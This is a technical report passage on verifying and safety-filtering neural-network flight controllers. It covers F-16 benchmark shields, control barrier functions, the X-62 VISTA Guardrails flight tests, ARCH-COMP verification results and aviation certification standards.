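| S1 | Throttle rate limit, slight sensor noise | 4% for 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| S2 | Throttle cap, more delay or noise | 3% for 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
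| S3 | Morelli's smooth aerodynamics, throttle cap, stronger noise and delay, a change of target mid-run | 2% for 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

In normal conditions, the shields only make the controller slower to settle. When the target speed drops from 500 to 450 ft/s, the network settles in 2.3 seconds alone, 4.7 with the rate limiter and 6.3 with the conformal shield. All three end about 1.45 ft/s from the target.

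In the hardest scenario, the conformal shield met the requirement in 19 of 20 runs, the rate limiter in 15, and the network alone in 12. By an exact test, if the shield and the network alone were equally good, a gap as large as theirs would appear about one time in 50. The gap between the shield and the rate limiter would appear about one time in six, so 20 runs are too few to tell whether the shield's statistical method improves on simply slowing the throttle.

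The rate limiter's result in that scenario also contains an error. Beirami and Islam report a mean robustness of 0.017. With an allowed error of 2%, a successful run scores at most 0.02 and a failed run scores below zero, so the mean cannot be above 0.015 if five of the 20 runs failed. Either the mean or the success rate is wrong, or the software calculated robustness differently from the stated requirement.

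### Why this is a test result and not a guarantee

Beirami and Islam's method does not support their conclusion that the shield gives a strong probabilistic guarantee even when conditions change. The 30% miss rate applies to a single prediction a tenth of a second ahead. If the errors at successive steps were independent, all six predictions in one forecast would stay within the bound only about 12% of the time, and the run lasts 600 steps. The paper has no calculation that extends the bound from one step to the whole run.

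The calibration runs also came from normal conditions, which S1 to S3 change, so the old and new errors come from different distributions. A known remedy is to widen the bound by an amount that depends on how different the new conditions can be. Beirami and Islam treat this as optional and give no limit on the difference. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), which they cite for the remedy, illustrates it on the F-16 with random noise around one recorded flight. The standard deviation of the noise rises from 3 to 3.5, a much milder change than a new aerodynamic model, a delay and a moving target together.

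Beirami and Islam calibrated the shield on runs in which the network had full control. Even in normal conditions, shielded flights reach speeds and throttle settings that differ from those in the calibration runs.

The paper also leaves unclear how much the network contributes to the shielded runs. Its formula picks the throttle setting with the best worst-case score among those close to the previous setting, and does not include the network's command. In the step-by-step description, the shield instead applies the "most permissive" safe setting, a term the description does not define. If the software follows the formula, the shield chooses the throttle without using the network.

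*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) shows what a sounder statistical claim involves, although it covers the F-16 model's standard controller and not a learned one. The researchers simulated ground-avoidance manoeuvres from random starts. They used 1,520 runs to train a network that predicts altitude, 5,680 to calibrate its errors and 100 to test the result. After watching 2.3 seconds of a flight, the method had to judge whether the aircraft would stay above an altitude of 750 for the next two seconds. (The paper says metres, although the simulator works in feet.)

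The researchers calibrated the error in the robustness value for the whole two-second stretch, so one bound covers all 200 time steps. The bound was designed to hold for 95% of flights and held for 96 of the 100 test flights. Every flight the method classified as safe was safe.

A second version bounds the altitude at each time step separately. To keep the total risk at 5%, it allows each of the 200 steps a risk of one in 4,000, which requires at least 3,999 calibration flights. With 5,680 flights, the bound at each step is the largest error seen in any flight. This version was more cautious, but it can show which part of the flight causes concern.

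The 95% guarantee is an average over the chosen distribution of flights, like the bound from crash-free random runs, so it could hold even if its bound failed for many steep dives. Later F-16 examples also use narrow distributions. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), the starting altitude has a mean of 1,000 feet and a standard deviation of 10 feet.

The same statistics can be used to warn a pilot without taking over. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that does this for test pilots. It uses a three-variable flight model from members of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, with uncertain parameters. The monitor must raise an alert at least 0.25 seconds before the aircraft's sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, the point at which a flight counts as unsafe. The team calibrated it on 50 unsafe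 simulated flights, so the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is one in 51, or about 2%. In tests on 500 simulated flights, the miss rate stayed within the guaranteed level. The guarantee holds only for aircraft drawn from the same range of parameters, and a quarter of a second leaves a pilot very little time to react.

### Learned controllers for the whole aircraft

Researchers have also trained networks to fly the full F-16 model. In *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, So and Fan (2023) set a harder task than recovering from a dive. The aircraft has to settle between 50 and 150 feet above the ground while staying in a corridor 400 feet wide and 1,000 feet high. Their version of the model has 17 variables, and the network sets all four control inputs.

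Reinforcement learning usually handles such limits by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the aircraft breaks one. If the developer sets the penalty too small, the network ignores the limits, and if it is too large, training becomes unstable. So and Fan's method, EFPPO, instead gives the network a budget for error, which measures how far the aircraft is from its target over the run. The network's score is either the worst violation of a limit or the error minus the budget, whichever is larger. With a large budget, only the violations matter. A second step finds the smallest budget at which the score is still zero or below, which gives the best flight that breaks no limit.

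| Training method | Runs that broke no limit | Runs that settled at the target altitude |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 0% | 91.7% |
| PPO, penalty weight 1 | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| PPO, penalty weight 10 | 0% | 9.2% |
| CPPO, which adjusts the penalty during training | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| EFPPO | 82.3% | 84.3% |

EFPPO is the only method that does well on both measures. But its two figures differ by two percentage points, so at least 2% of its runs broke a limit before reaching the target altitude.

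The 17.7% of runs that broke a limit may not all be failures of the network. So and Fan drew the starting states from a rough box because nobody knows exactly which states are recoverable, and some of those starts may have been unrecoverable. These are test results from 2023, and the paper gives neither a proof nor a statistical bound for the F-16.

It is unclear whether anyone has published a learned controller for the benchmark's own dive recovery since 2025. In the closest recent work, *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues (2026) trained a network for a different aircraft, Turkish Aerospace's Hürjet jet trainer, using the company's own simulator. The network takes a 16-by-16 grid of distances to the terrain ahead and commands the ailerons and elevator. Unlike the F-16 benchmark, this problem includes hills.

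However, Sevgili and colleagues report no success rate. Their evidence is plots of a rescue, a video and the approval of the company's experts. Their reward also gives the same penalty, −250, for hitting the ground and for exceeding the negative g limit of −2. A pilot would much rather overstress the airframe than crash, but this reward gives the network no reason to prefer it.

### How a barrier function corrects a command

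A safety filter sits between a controller and the aircraft and changes only the commands that would lead to danger. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, which is closely related to the barrier certificates described for the F-16 dive. A barrier certificate shows that one fixed controller is safe, while a control barrier function shows that every state in a certain region has at least one available command that keeps the aircraft in that region. The filter uses the function to identify those commands.

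The invented aircraft that moves only up and down makes a good example. Suppose it can accelerate upwards at no more than 2 m/s². Descending at speed s, it needs s²/4 metres to level out, so its margin at height h is

b = h − s²/4.

If b is zero or more, full braking can still save the aircraft. The filter lets the margin shrink, but by no more than a fixed fraction of itself per second. Taking that fraction as 1, the condition is b′ ≥ −b. Since b′ = s(u/2 − 1), the upward acceleration u must satisfy

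u ≥ 2 − 2b/s.

The filter applies the allowed command closest to the controller's command. At 100 metres and 18 m/s, the margin is 19 metres and any u above −0.11 is allowed, so a command of 0 goes through unchanged. At 90 metres and the same speed, the margin is 9 metres and u must be at least 1, so the filter raises a command of 0 to 1 but leaves a command of 1.5 unchanged. As the margin approaches zero, the required u rises to full braking. It never exceeds 2, so the aircraft can always supply it.

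The hard part for a real aircraft is finding a function with this last property. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) trains a network as the barrier function for the 16-variable F-16. An existing controller is simulated from many starting states, and the network is trained to predict the worst safety violation that follows from each. The paper proves that the true worst violation, as opposed to the network's prediction of it, is a valid barrier function, which means that if the existing controller can stay safe from a state, at least one safe command exists there.

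To test the filter, So and colleagues connected it to a controller that deliberately dives at the ground. They report only simulations for the F-16, in which the filter kept the aircraft safe from a larger region of starting states than the other methods they tried. But the trained network only approximates the exact quantity, and they stress that they cannot claim any safety guarantee without verifying the network.

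### Flying a filter on the VISTA

The X-62 VISTA is an F-16 modified to test new control software. In September 2024, a team working with the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base flew it with a barrier-function filter called Guardrails. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues write in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) that, to their knowledge, this was the first such filter on a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft.

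Guardrails does not search for the closest safe command. It mixes the pilot's command with that of a fixed backup manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = exp(−β × margin).

The number β sets how early the backup starts to take effect. The software computes the margin by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the current state and finding how close the aircraft would come to a limit. It also checks that the manoeuvre ends in a state from which the aircraft can stay safe. At the limit, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

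For the invented aircraft, the backup manoeuvre is to brake at 2 m/s², and the simulated margin is the same b as before. The table shows what each method does when a controller commands no braking at 18 m/s, with β set to 0.1 per metre for illustration.

| Height | Margin | Closest safe command | Blended command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 39 m | 0 | 0.04 |
| 100 m | 19 m | 0 | 0.30 |
| 90 m | 9 m | 1.00 | 0.81 |
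| 81 m | 0 m | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Blending changes some commands that were already safe, but it is smooth, needs no optimisation during flight, and works with a margin that the software can get only by simulation.

The VISTA's backup manoeuvre was a level turn of up to 180 degrees, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary without changing its altitude. The filter adjusted the commanded roll rate and the commanded g-load. It had three kinds of limit to enforce:

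- a g-load between 0.2 and 4;
- an altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet;
- a geofence, a line on the map that the aircraft must not cross.

The team made five flights with 14 planned trials, called test points, some of which combined several limits. The pilot was told to try to break the limits, in one case repeatedly for ten minutes. Singletary and colleagues report that the filter passed all 14 trials and that the aircraft never crossed the geofence or left the altitude band. In one test, the pilot tried to bank towards the fence for about 25 seconds, but the filter cancelled most of the command and kept the aircraft flying alongside the fence. In another, the aircraft followed the fence at a bank of 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle takes about 3.9 g, just under the limit.

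The measured g-load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues had modelled the aircraft's response to a g command as a simple lag, which never overshoots, so capping the command was enough to guarantee the limit in the model. The real response is more complicated, and the guarantee did not hold on the aircraft.

The rest of the guarantee depends on similar simplifications. The filter's model has eight variables, compared with 16 in the F-16 benchmark. It treats the aircraft as a point that always travels in the direction its nose points, ignores wind, and does not control air speed. Singletary and colleagues cite theory showing that filters built on simple models can keep more complex robots safe in practice, and argue that it applies here, but they do not work out a bound for the VISTA.

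In the flights, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The filter also intervened quite far above the altitude floor, restricting the pilot more than necessary. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on angle of attack and pitch to prevent this.

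Fourteen successes are also too few for a strong statistical claim. The team chose each trial, so the trials were neither random nor independent. Even if they had been, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 19%.

The approaches were also gentler than the benchmark's. In the test that combined the floor and the geofence, the pilot flew towards both with the nose about five degrees down, while the benchmark's dives start at 63 to 72 degrees nose-down. The backup turn assumes an upright aircraft and is not a dive recovery.

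In every test that Singletary and colleagues describe, Guardrails filtered the commands of a human pilot, not a learned controller. They write in their introduction that it supervises both human pilots and AI controllers, and the VISTA can fly under AI control. A network might push against the limits in ways that the pilot didn't, for example by changing its command many times a second.

### Verify the network, or filter it?

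Verification and filtering can use the same condition, which for the invented aircraft is u ≥ 2 − 2b/s. A verification tool must prove before the flight that the network's command satisfies the condition in every state with a non-negative margin, as Teuber and colleagues did with their rules for VerticalCAS. A filter checks the condition only in the aircraft's current state and corrects the command if necessary. Filtering therefore takes much less computation, and the amount hardly depends on the size of the network.

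The main argument for verification is that it establishes before take-off whether the controller is safe. A verified network needs no second system to interrupt it, so the aircraft doesn't bob at the limit or lose performance. Verification also finds faults while developers can still fix them. However, it scales poorly. The tools have proved properties of networks with at most a thousand neurons, over seconds of flight, and none of the work described here includes a published proof for a network controller of the full F-16 model. Any change to the network also invalidates the proof, so developers would have to repeat it after each round of training.

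The argument for filtering is that the safety case does not depend on the controller. Engineers only have to check the filter, its model and its backup manoeuvre, and the same filter can supervise a human pilot, a neural network or a later version of that network. Filtering is most useful when the controller is too large to verify.

A safety filter is only as good as its model and its barrier function. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted an approximately linear model to each of six simulated systems and built a filter from it, with an allowance for the model's error. On a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, the filter kept it at a safe altitude throughout training. On two simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit, the model fitted so badly that the allowance made every command acceptable. The filter therefore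 never intervened, and the robots broke the limit throughout training.

A filter also enforces only the limits it was given. The VISTA's filter kept the aircraft above the floor but did not stop it from losing speed, because speed was not one of its limits. A filter cannot rescue an aircraft from a state where no command is safe, such as a 72-degree dive at 540 ft/s below about 1,440 feet.

One way to combine the strategies is to limit how much of the command the network controls. In *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026), a network outputs a correction of limited size, which a conventional controller treats as a disturbance, like a gust. That controller uses sliding-mode control, which acts strongly enough to overcome any disturbance up to a known size, so the only fact about the network that the stability argument needs is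 the size limit. In simulated recoveries of an F-18 from loss of control, the combination gave the best overall balance, with less overshoot and oscillation than either part alone. These are simulation results with a supporting mathematical analysis, and limiting the network's correction also limits how much it can improve the controller.

Another approach is to learn the barrier function and then verify it instead of the controller. So and colleagues suggest using neural-network verification tools for this. As with Teuber and colleagues' rules, errors would not accumulate from one control period to the next. The network So and colleagues trained for the F-16 has 768 neurons, within the size that closed-loop tools already handle. But the barrier condition also involves the aircraft's equations, so a tool would still have to deal with the wind tunnel tables, across 16 variables.

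## How far do the results carry over to other tools, other years and real aircraft?

The verdicts carry over well between tools that analyse the same closed loop and have barely changed since 2024, but they carry over poorly to real aircraft. None of the six flight models includes wind or sensor error, and the networks have no more than a thousand neurons, as in 2020.

### Agreement between tools

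The 12 problems in the 2026 neural category contain 23 cases, because some problems come with several networks or starting speeds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all analyse the sampled closed loop. They never contradicted each other, and in 21 of the 23 cases at least two of them reached the same definite verdict. The exceptions are docking and CartPole, in which a network balances a pole on a moving cart.

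The three tools represent sets differently, so they are unlikely to share a programming error that gives the same wrong answer 21 times. But they use the same problem files, so an error in those would affect all three.

In 2020, each team ran its tool on its own computer. Johnson and colleagues list four different machines and decline to rank the tools partly for that reason. Since 2023, all the tools have run on one server, which in 2026 had a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory.

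Each team submits its tool as a repeatability package before the teams write the joint report. The package contains scripts that run the tool and a Dockerfile, which gives instructions for rebuilding the tool with all the software it depends on (Holzinger and Ladner 2026, *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*). An automated system runs the package on the server. Dockerfiles were still optional in 2019, and *ARCH-COMP19 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Johnson 2019) lists several tools without one, including CORA, which competed in a different category that year.

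A successful rerun shows that a published program produces the published verdict, but not that the program contains the right equations. The organisers share the plant models as simple code and the requirements as a text file, and each team can introduce mistakes when translating them into its own tool's language. The VerticalCAS time equation, for example, is correct in the 2020 report but counts in the wrong direction in the 2024 and 2026 reports. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard file that would hold the plant, the network connection, the control period and the requirement together, which should make such mistakes rarer.

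Running times are harder to compare than verdicts, even on one server. In the TORA problem, a network steadies a cart on a spring by turning a weight. For one of the TORA networks, JuliaReach cut the initial set into 240 pieces and analysed them one after another in 66 seconds, while CROWN-Reach used 12 pieces and took 3 seconds. If JuliaReach's pieces were spread over the server's 64 cores, they would take little more than a second. The server's published specification lists no graphics processor, although CROWN-Reach and immrax can use one.

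### What each team changes

The teams choose settings for each problem separately. JuliaReach's numerical tolerance for the plant ranges from 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums to 0.5 for docking. CROWN-Reach splits the initial set into 225 pieces for one double pendulum and leaves it whole for most other problems. An engineer with a new aircraft would have to find such settings without knowing the correct result in advance.

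CORA and JuliaReach need custom programs for VerticalCAS, and results from 2020 illustrate the risk of relying on such programs. NNV's developers, who had done extra work to support the problem, reported that the ownship came too close to the intruder from all four descent speeds, even with a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration. VenMAS, the tool that Akintunde and colleagues built, proved that an ownship descending at 19.5 feet per second never comes too close. The two results contradict each other, and Johnson and colleagues print both without reconciling them. The 2026 tools agree with VenMAS.

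VenMAS also proved a stronger result for this case than the 2026 tools, because its proof covers every acceleration the pilot could choose, while those tools fix the pilot's behaviour in advance. For a descent at 22.5 feet per second, it found a run with separations of 110.5, 100.1 and 97.7 feet, which matches the hand calculation for a pilot who always takes the gentlest permitted climb.

The teams also report partial proofs differently. CORA proved CartPole only for an initial set with each of its four ranges cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the volume, and its results table marks the problem as verified, with an asterisk. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor and docking problems for reduced sets, but its table marks both as unknown. A reader who counted the problems marked verified would credit CORA but not JuliaReach for the same kind of result.

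### One pendulum, two verdicts

The single pendulum shows how much a verdict can depend on when the controller acts. A motor must swing a ball on a rigid beam towards the upright position. The ball starts between 1 and 1.175 radians (57 to 67 degrees) from upright and may be moving away at up to 0.2 radians per second. From half a second to one second after the start, the angle must be between 0 and 1 radian.

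CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach prove this when each command is held for 0.05 seconds. With continuous feedback, immrax finds a run that misses the half-second deadline.

Results from 2020 suggest that the margin is narrow. The initial set extended to 1.2 radians that year, and NNV, OVERT and VenMAS all found violations. OVERT and VenMAS, which follow the motion in steps of 0.05 seconds, found that the requirement fails at the tenth step, which is the deadline, and holds from the eleventh. In their version, the slowest run is therefore at most one control period late.

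A held command is on average 0.025 seconds old. While the pendulum speeds up towards upright, an older command is based on a larger angle and a lower speed, so it probably pushes harder than a fresh one. The sampled pendulum then arrives slightly earlier, as the sampled drone did in the earlier example. If the controller meets a requirement only because its commands are slightly out of date, it may fail that requirement on a real flight computer, where timing varies.

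Simulating the plant in coarse steps can distort the result far more. The competition's discrete-time versions use forward Euler integration, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step Δt:

x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))·Δt.

The error is easy to calculate for TORA. Without the turning weight, the cart's position x₁ and speed x₂ follow x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = −x₁, and the cart swings with constant amplitude. In the Euler version, the amplitude is multiplied by √(1 + Δt²) at every step. Over 20 seconds, it grows 1,024-fold with one-second steps and 2.7-fold with 0.1-second steps. In the OVERT team's 2020 simulation with one-second steps, the cart ended up hundreds of units from the centre, though it has to stay within 2 units. Johnson and colleagues warn that such results cannot be compared directly with those for the continuous plant.

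### From 2019 to 2026

The neural category began with three tools and five problems (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019). By 2022 it had ten problems (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*).

| Edition | Tools | Problems | Shared server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 | 5 | no |
| 2020 | 4 | 7 | no |
| 2021 | 3 | 7 | no |
| 2022 | 4 | 10 | no |
| 2023 | 3 | 10 | yes |
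| 2024 | 5 | 12 | yes |
| 2025 | 5 | 12 | yes |
| 2026 | 4 | 12 | yes |

No tool has taken part in every edition. NNV came closest, taking part from 2019 to 2025. None of the four tools from 2020 took part in 2026, so progress over the whole period reflects new tools as well as better versions of old ones.

All seven of the 2020 problems are still in use, so they give a rough measure of progress. In 2020, five had at least one definite verdict, while the double pendulum and Airplane had none. In 2026, the tools settled all seven.

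The 2020 and 2026 results are not directly comparable. Some of the 2020 proofs covered a modified system. ReachNN* could not handle the original network for the cruise control problem, so its developers trained a smoother replacement and verified that. VenMAS approximated the sine function in several plants with a small neural network. The organisers have also changed some problems since 2020. They narrowed the single pendulum's initial set and relaxed the less robust double pendulum's limits from [−1, 1.7] to [−1.7, 2]. The 2026 proof for the double pendulum therefore does not show that it meets the 2020 limits.

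An "unknown" result on the Airplane problem may have concealed a real violation. In 2020, NNV computed 13 of the 20 control steps in 501 seconds. Its computed set crossed the sideways limits, which the team attributed to over-approximation. In 2026, JuliaReach found a real run that crosses the limit within seven steps. If the network is the same, NNV's set crossed the limit at least partly because the airplane can cross it. The organisers doubled the sideways limit between the two years, but a run that breaks the wider limit also breaks the narrower one.

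The problems have not changed since 2024, and the verdicts have hardly changed. CORA settled 19 of the 23 cases for the full initial set in 2024 and 20 in 2026, with the navigation robot's ordinary network as the additional case. Sasaki and colleagues describe the verdicts as essentially unchanged from 2025 to 2026.

The notable gain in 2026 is JuliaReach's speed:

| Case | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
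| TORA, staying in a box for 20 s | 232 s | 66 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | 40 min | 14 min |
| Single pendulum | 11 s | 4 s |
| Unicycle (a simple car model) | 16 s | 7 s |

Some of this gain may make up for an earlier slowdown. JuliaReach's developers rewrote their Taylor model libraries partly because changes in the Julia compiler had made the old code much slower. It is unclear how the 2026 times compare with those of the old code on the old compiler.

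When the benchmarks and the server stay the same, researchers can attribute a faster time to the tool, but they can't tell whether its algorithm improved or its developers found better settings for a familiar problem. Teams also learn the answers to the benchmarks, and the time this takes may not be counted. For example, JuliaReach's time of 1.9 seconds for Airplane does not include the time its developers took to find a starting state that fails.

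A tool's time can also rise for reasons the tables omit. CORA took 26 seconds on its reduced CartPole set in 2024 and 227 seconds in 2026, with the same verdict. The 2026 set may be larger, in which case the longer time reflects a stronger result. The suite also has no problems that are new to the developers, so the results don't show how a tool performs before its developers have tuned it.

### What the models leave out

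The next table compares the flight problems with a fielded flight control system. The last column is a general description, and details vary between aircraft.

| Feature | Five neural problems | F-16 model | Fielded system |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 3 to 12 | 16 | The aircraft's, plus those of sensors, actuators and filters |
| Aerodynamics | None | Wind tunnel tables | Real airflow, which also depends on the aircraft's load |
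| Switching | Nine networks in VerticalCAS, none elsewhere | Recovery modes, engine changes | Flight modes, changing gains, backup modes after failures |
| Sensors | Exact | Exact | Noise, bias and delay |
| Actuators | Instant | Instant surfaces, lagging engine | Limited speed and travel |
| Wind | None | None | Steady wind and gusts |
| Duration | 2 to 40 s | 15 s | Hours |
| Starting states | For example, 4 feet of altitude in VerticalCAS | Three angles, with ranges of 9 to 45 degrees | Any state the aircraft might reach |
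| Controller | Network of at most a thousand neurons | Two regulators and a mode list | Mostly conventional control laws |

The number of state variables is less of an obstacle than it looks. Adding a simple lag for each of the F-16 model's three control surfaces and for each of the five measurements that the regulators use would bring the total to 24 variables. If the size of a Taylor model grows with the cube of the number of variables, as Shen and Chou describe for conventional tools, a model with 24 variables would be eight times the size of one with the quadrotor's 12. That is a large increase but not a hopeless one, since CORA verifies the quadrotor benchmark in about half a minute.

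Sensor errors could change the verdict. The quadrotor has to hover between 0.94 and 1.06 metres. If its altimeter reads 0.07 metres too high and the network steers the reading to 1 metre, the middle of that band, the drone hovers at 0.93 metres. It then fails the requirement, even though CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the model with exact sensors meets it.

Wind would cause a similar shift. The networks take only the plant's current state as input, so they cannot add up a lasting error as the F-16 model's integrators do. In a steady downdraught, the quadrotor would sink until the network's extra thrust balanced the wind, and then stay at that height. If the downdraught pushed with 0.5 newtons, less than 4% of the drone's weight, the network would need to add more than 8 newtons of thrust per metre of error to keep the drone within 0.06 metres of the middle of the band.

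Only one of the 12 problems, the unicycle, includes an outside disturbance, which can change the car's acceleration by up to 0.0001. Over ten seconds, that could displace the car by about 0.005 units if the network did not correct for it. JuliaReach's team treats the disturbance as an unknown constant. Gusts change over time, so a proof for an aircraft flying through them would need to cover disturbances that vary.

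Control frequency also matters. The CartPole network acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, which makes 500 rounds of feedback, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high frequency makes the computed sets grow, and this may be why no tool has verified CartPole for its full initial set. Flight control computers commonly run at least this fast. At CartPole's rate, the F-16's 15-second dive would take 750 rounds.

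The competition's starting ranges are also narrower than those researchers have covered with other methods. Teuber and colleagues checked VerticalCAS networks over 16,000 feet of relative altitude, 4,000 times the competition's range, but they had to use safety rules instead of reachable sets.

### Should the problems be harder?

The organisers, Sasaki and colleagues, call the benchmark networks "fairly simple" and ask for larger networks, richer plant dynamics or more demanding requirements. The limits on network size, including at most 12 inputs and six outputs, are the same as those Johnson and colleagues reported in 2020. The largest single network whose size the 2026 report gives is the docking controller's, with 512 neurons.

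Johnson and colleagues also hoped to add linear plants and plants that switch between modes. The docking problem added a linear plant, but no plant in the 2026 suite switches modes as the F-16's engine does when the afterburner turns on.

They also suggested proofs without a time limit. If the set of states at the end of a control period lies inside the set at its start, the aircraft can never leave the states computed for that period. For the drone that starts within 1 metre of its target, the range shrinks to 0.9 metres on either side after the first control period, so one period is enough to prove that it never strays more than 1 metre from the target. All the 2026 problems still have a time limit.

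Simple problems are useful for comparing methods, because a problem that no tool solves, such as Airplane or the double pendulum in 2020, does not show which method is better. They also help to identify what goes wrong, as the linear docking plant and the matched pair of navigation networks do. Docking and CartPole remain open, so the current suite is still challenging.

The ARCH-COMP suite has no large networks, so it cannot test claims about scale, such as the claim by CROWN-Reach's developers that their method for bounding networks can handle very large ones. The organisers could add harder problems and still keep the old ones, because CORA gets through all 23 cases in under 14 minutes.

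The F-16 model's engine problem would make a good intermediate step. It has only two variables, and Beirami and Islam have already trained a network to control the throttle. Verifying this network would involve the engine tables, the afterburner and 600 rounds of feedback, but not the other 14 variables of the full aircraft. It is unclear whether anyone has published a closed-loop proof in 2025 or 2026 for a much larger network or for an aircraft model with wind tunnel tables.

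### What certification would require

Civil aviation authorities assess airborne software against the standard DO-178C. Its supplement on formal methods, DO-333, dates from 2011 and lets a developer replace some reviews and tests with mathematical proof. The method must never give a result of true for a property that might be false, and the developer has to justify every assumption in the proof. Some testing on the actual flight computer is still necessary.

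Reachability tools are designed to meet the condition on false claims, but their implementations can fall short. In 2020, OVERT's and VenMAS's developers said their guarantees held apart from numerical errors. A custom program like the ones for VerticalCAS would need its own justification. A purely statistical result, such as GoTube's tube or a bound from random simulations, cannot meet the condition because it allows a stated chance of error.

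The assumptions would be harder to justify. A developer who submitted the quadrotor proof would have to explain why it is acceptable to assume exact sensors, instant thrust and still air, or show that the result holds without those assumptions.

DO-178C assumes conventional software, whose developers can trace each part of the code to a requirement. The individual weights of a trained network can't be traced this way, so a proof about the whole closed loop could fill part of that gap. It is unclear whether any civil or military authority has accepted such a proof for a learned flight controller.
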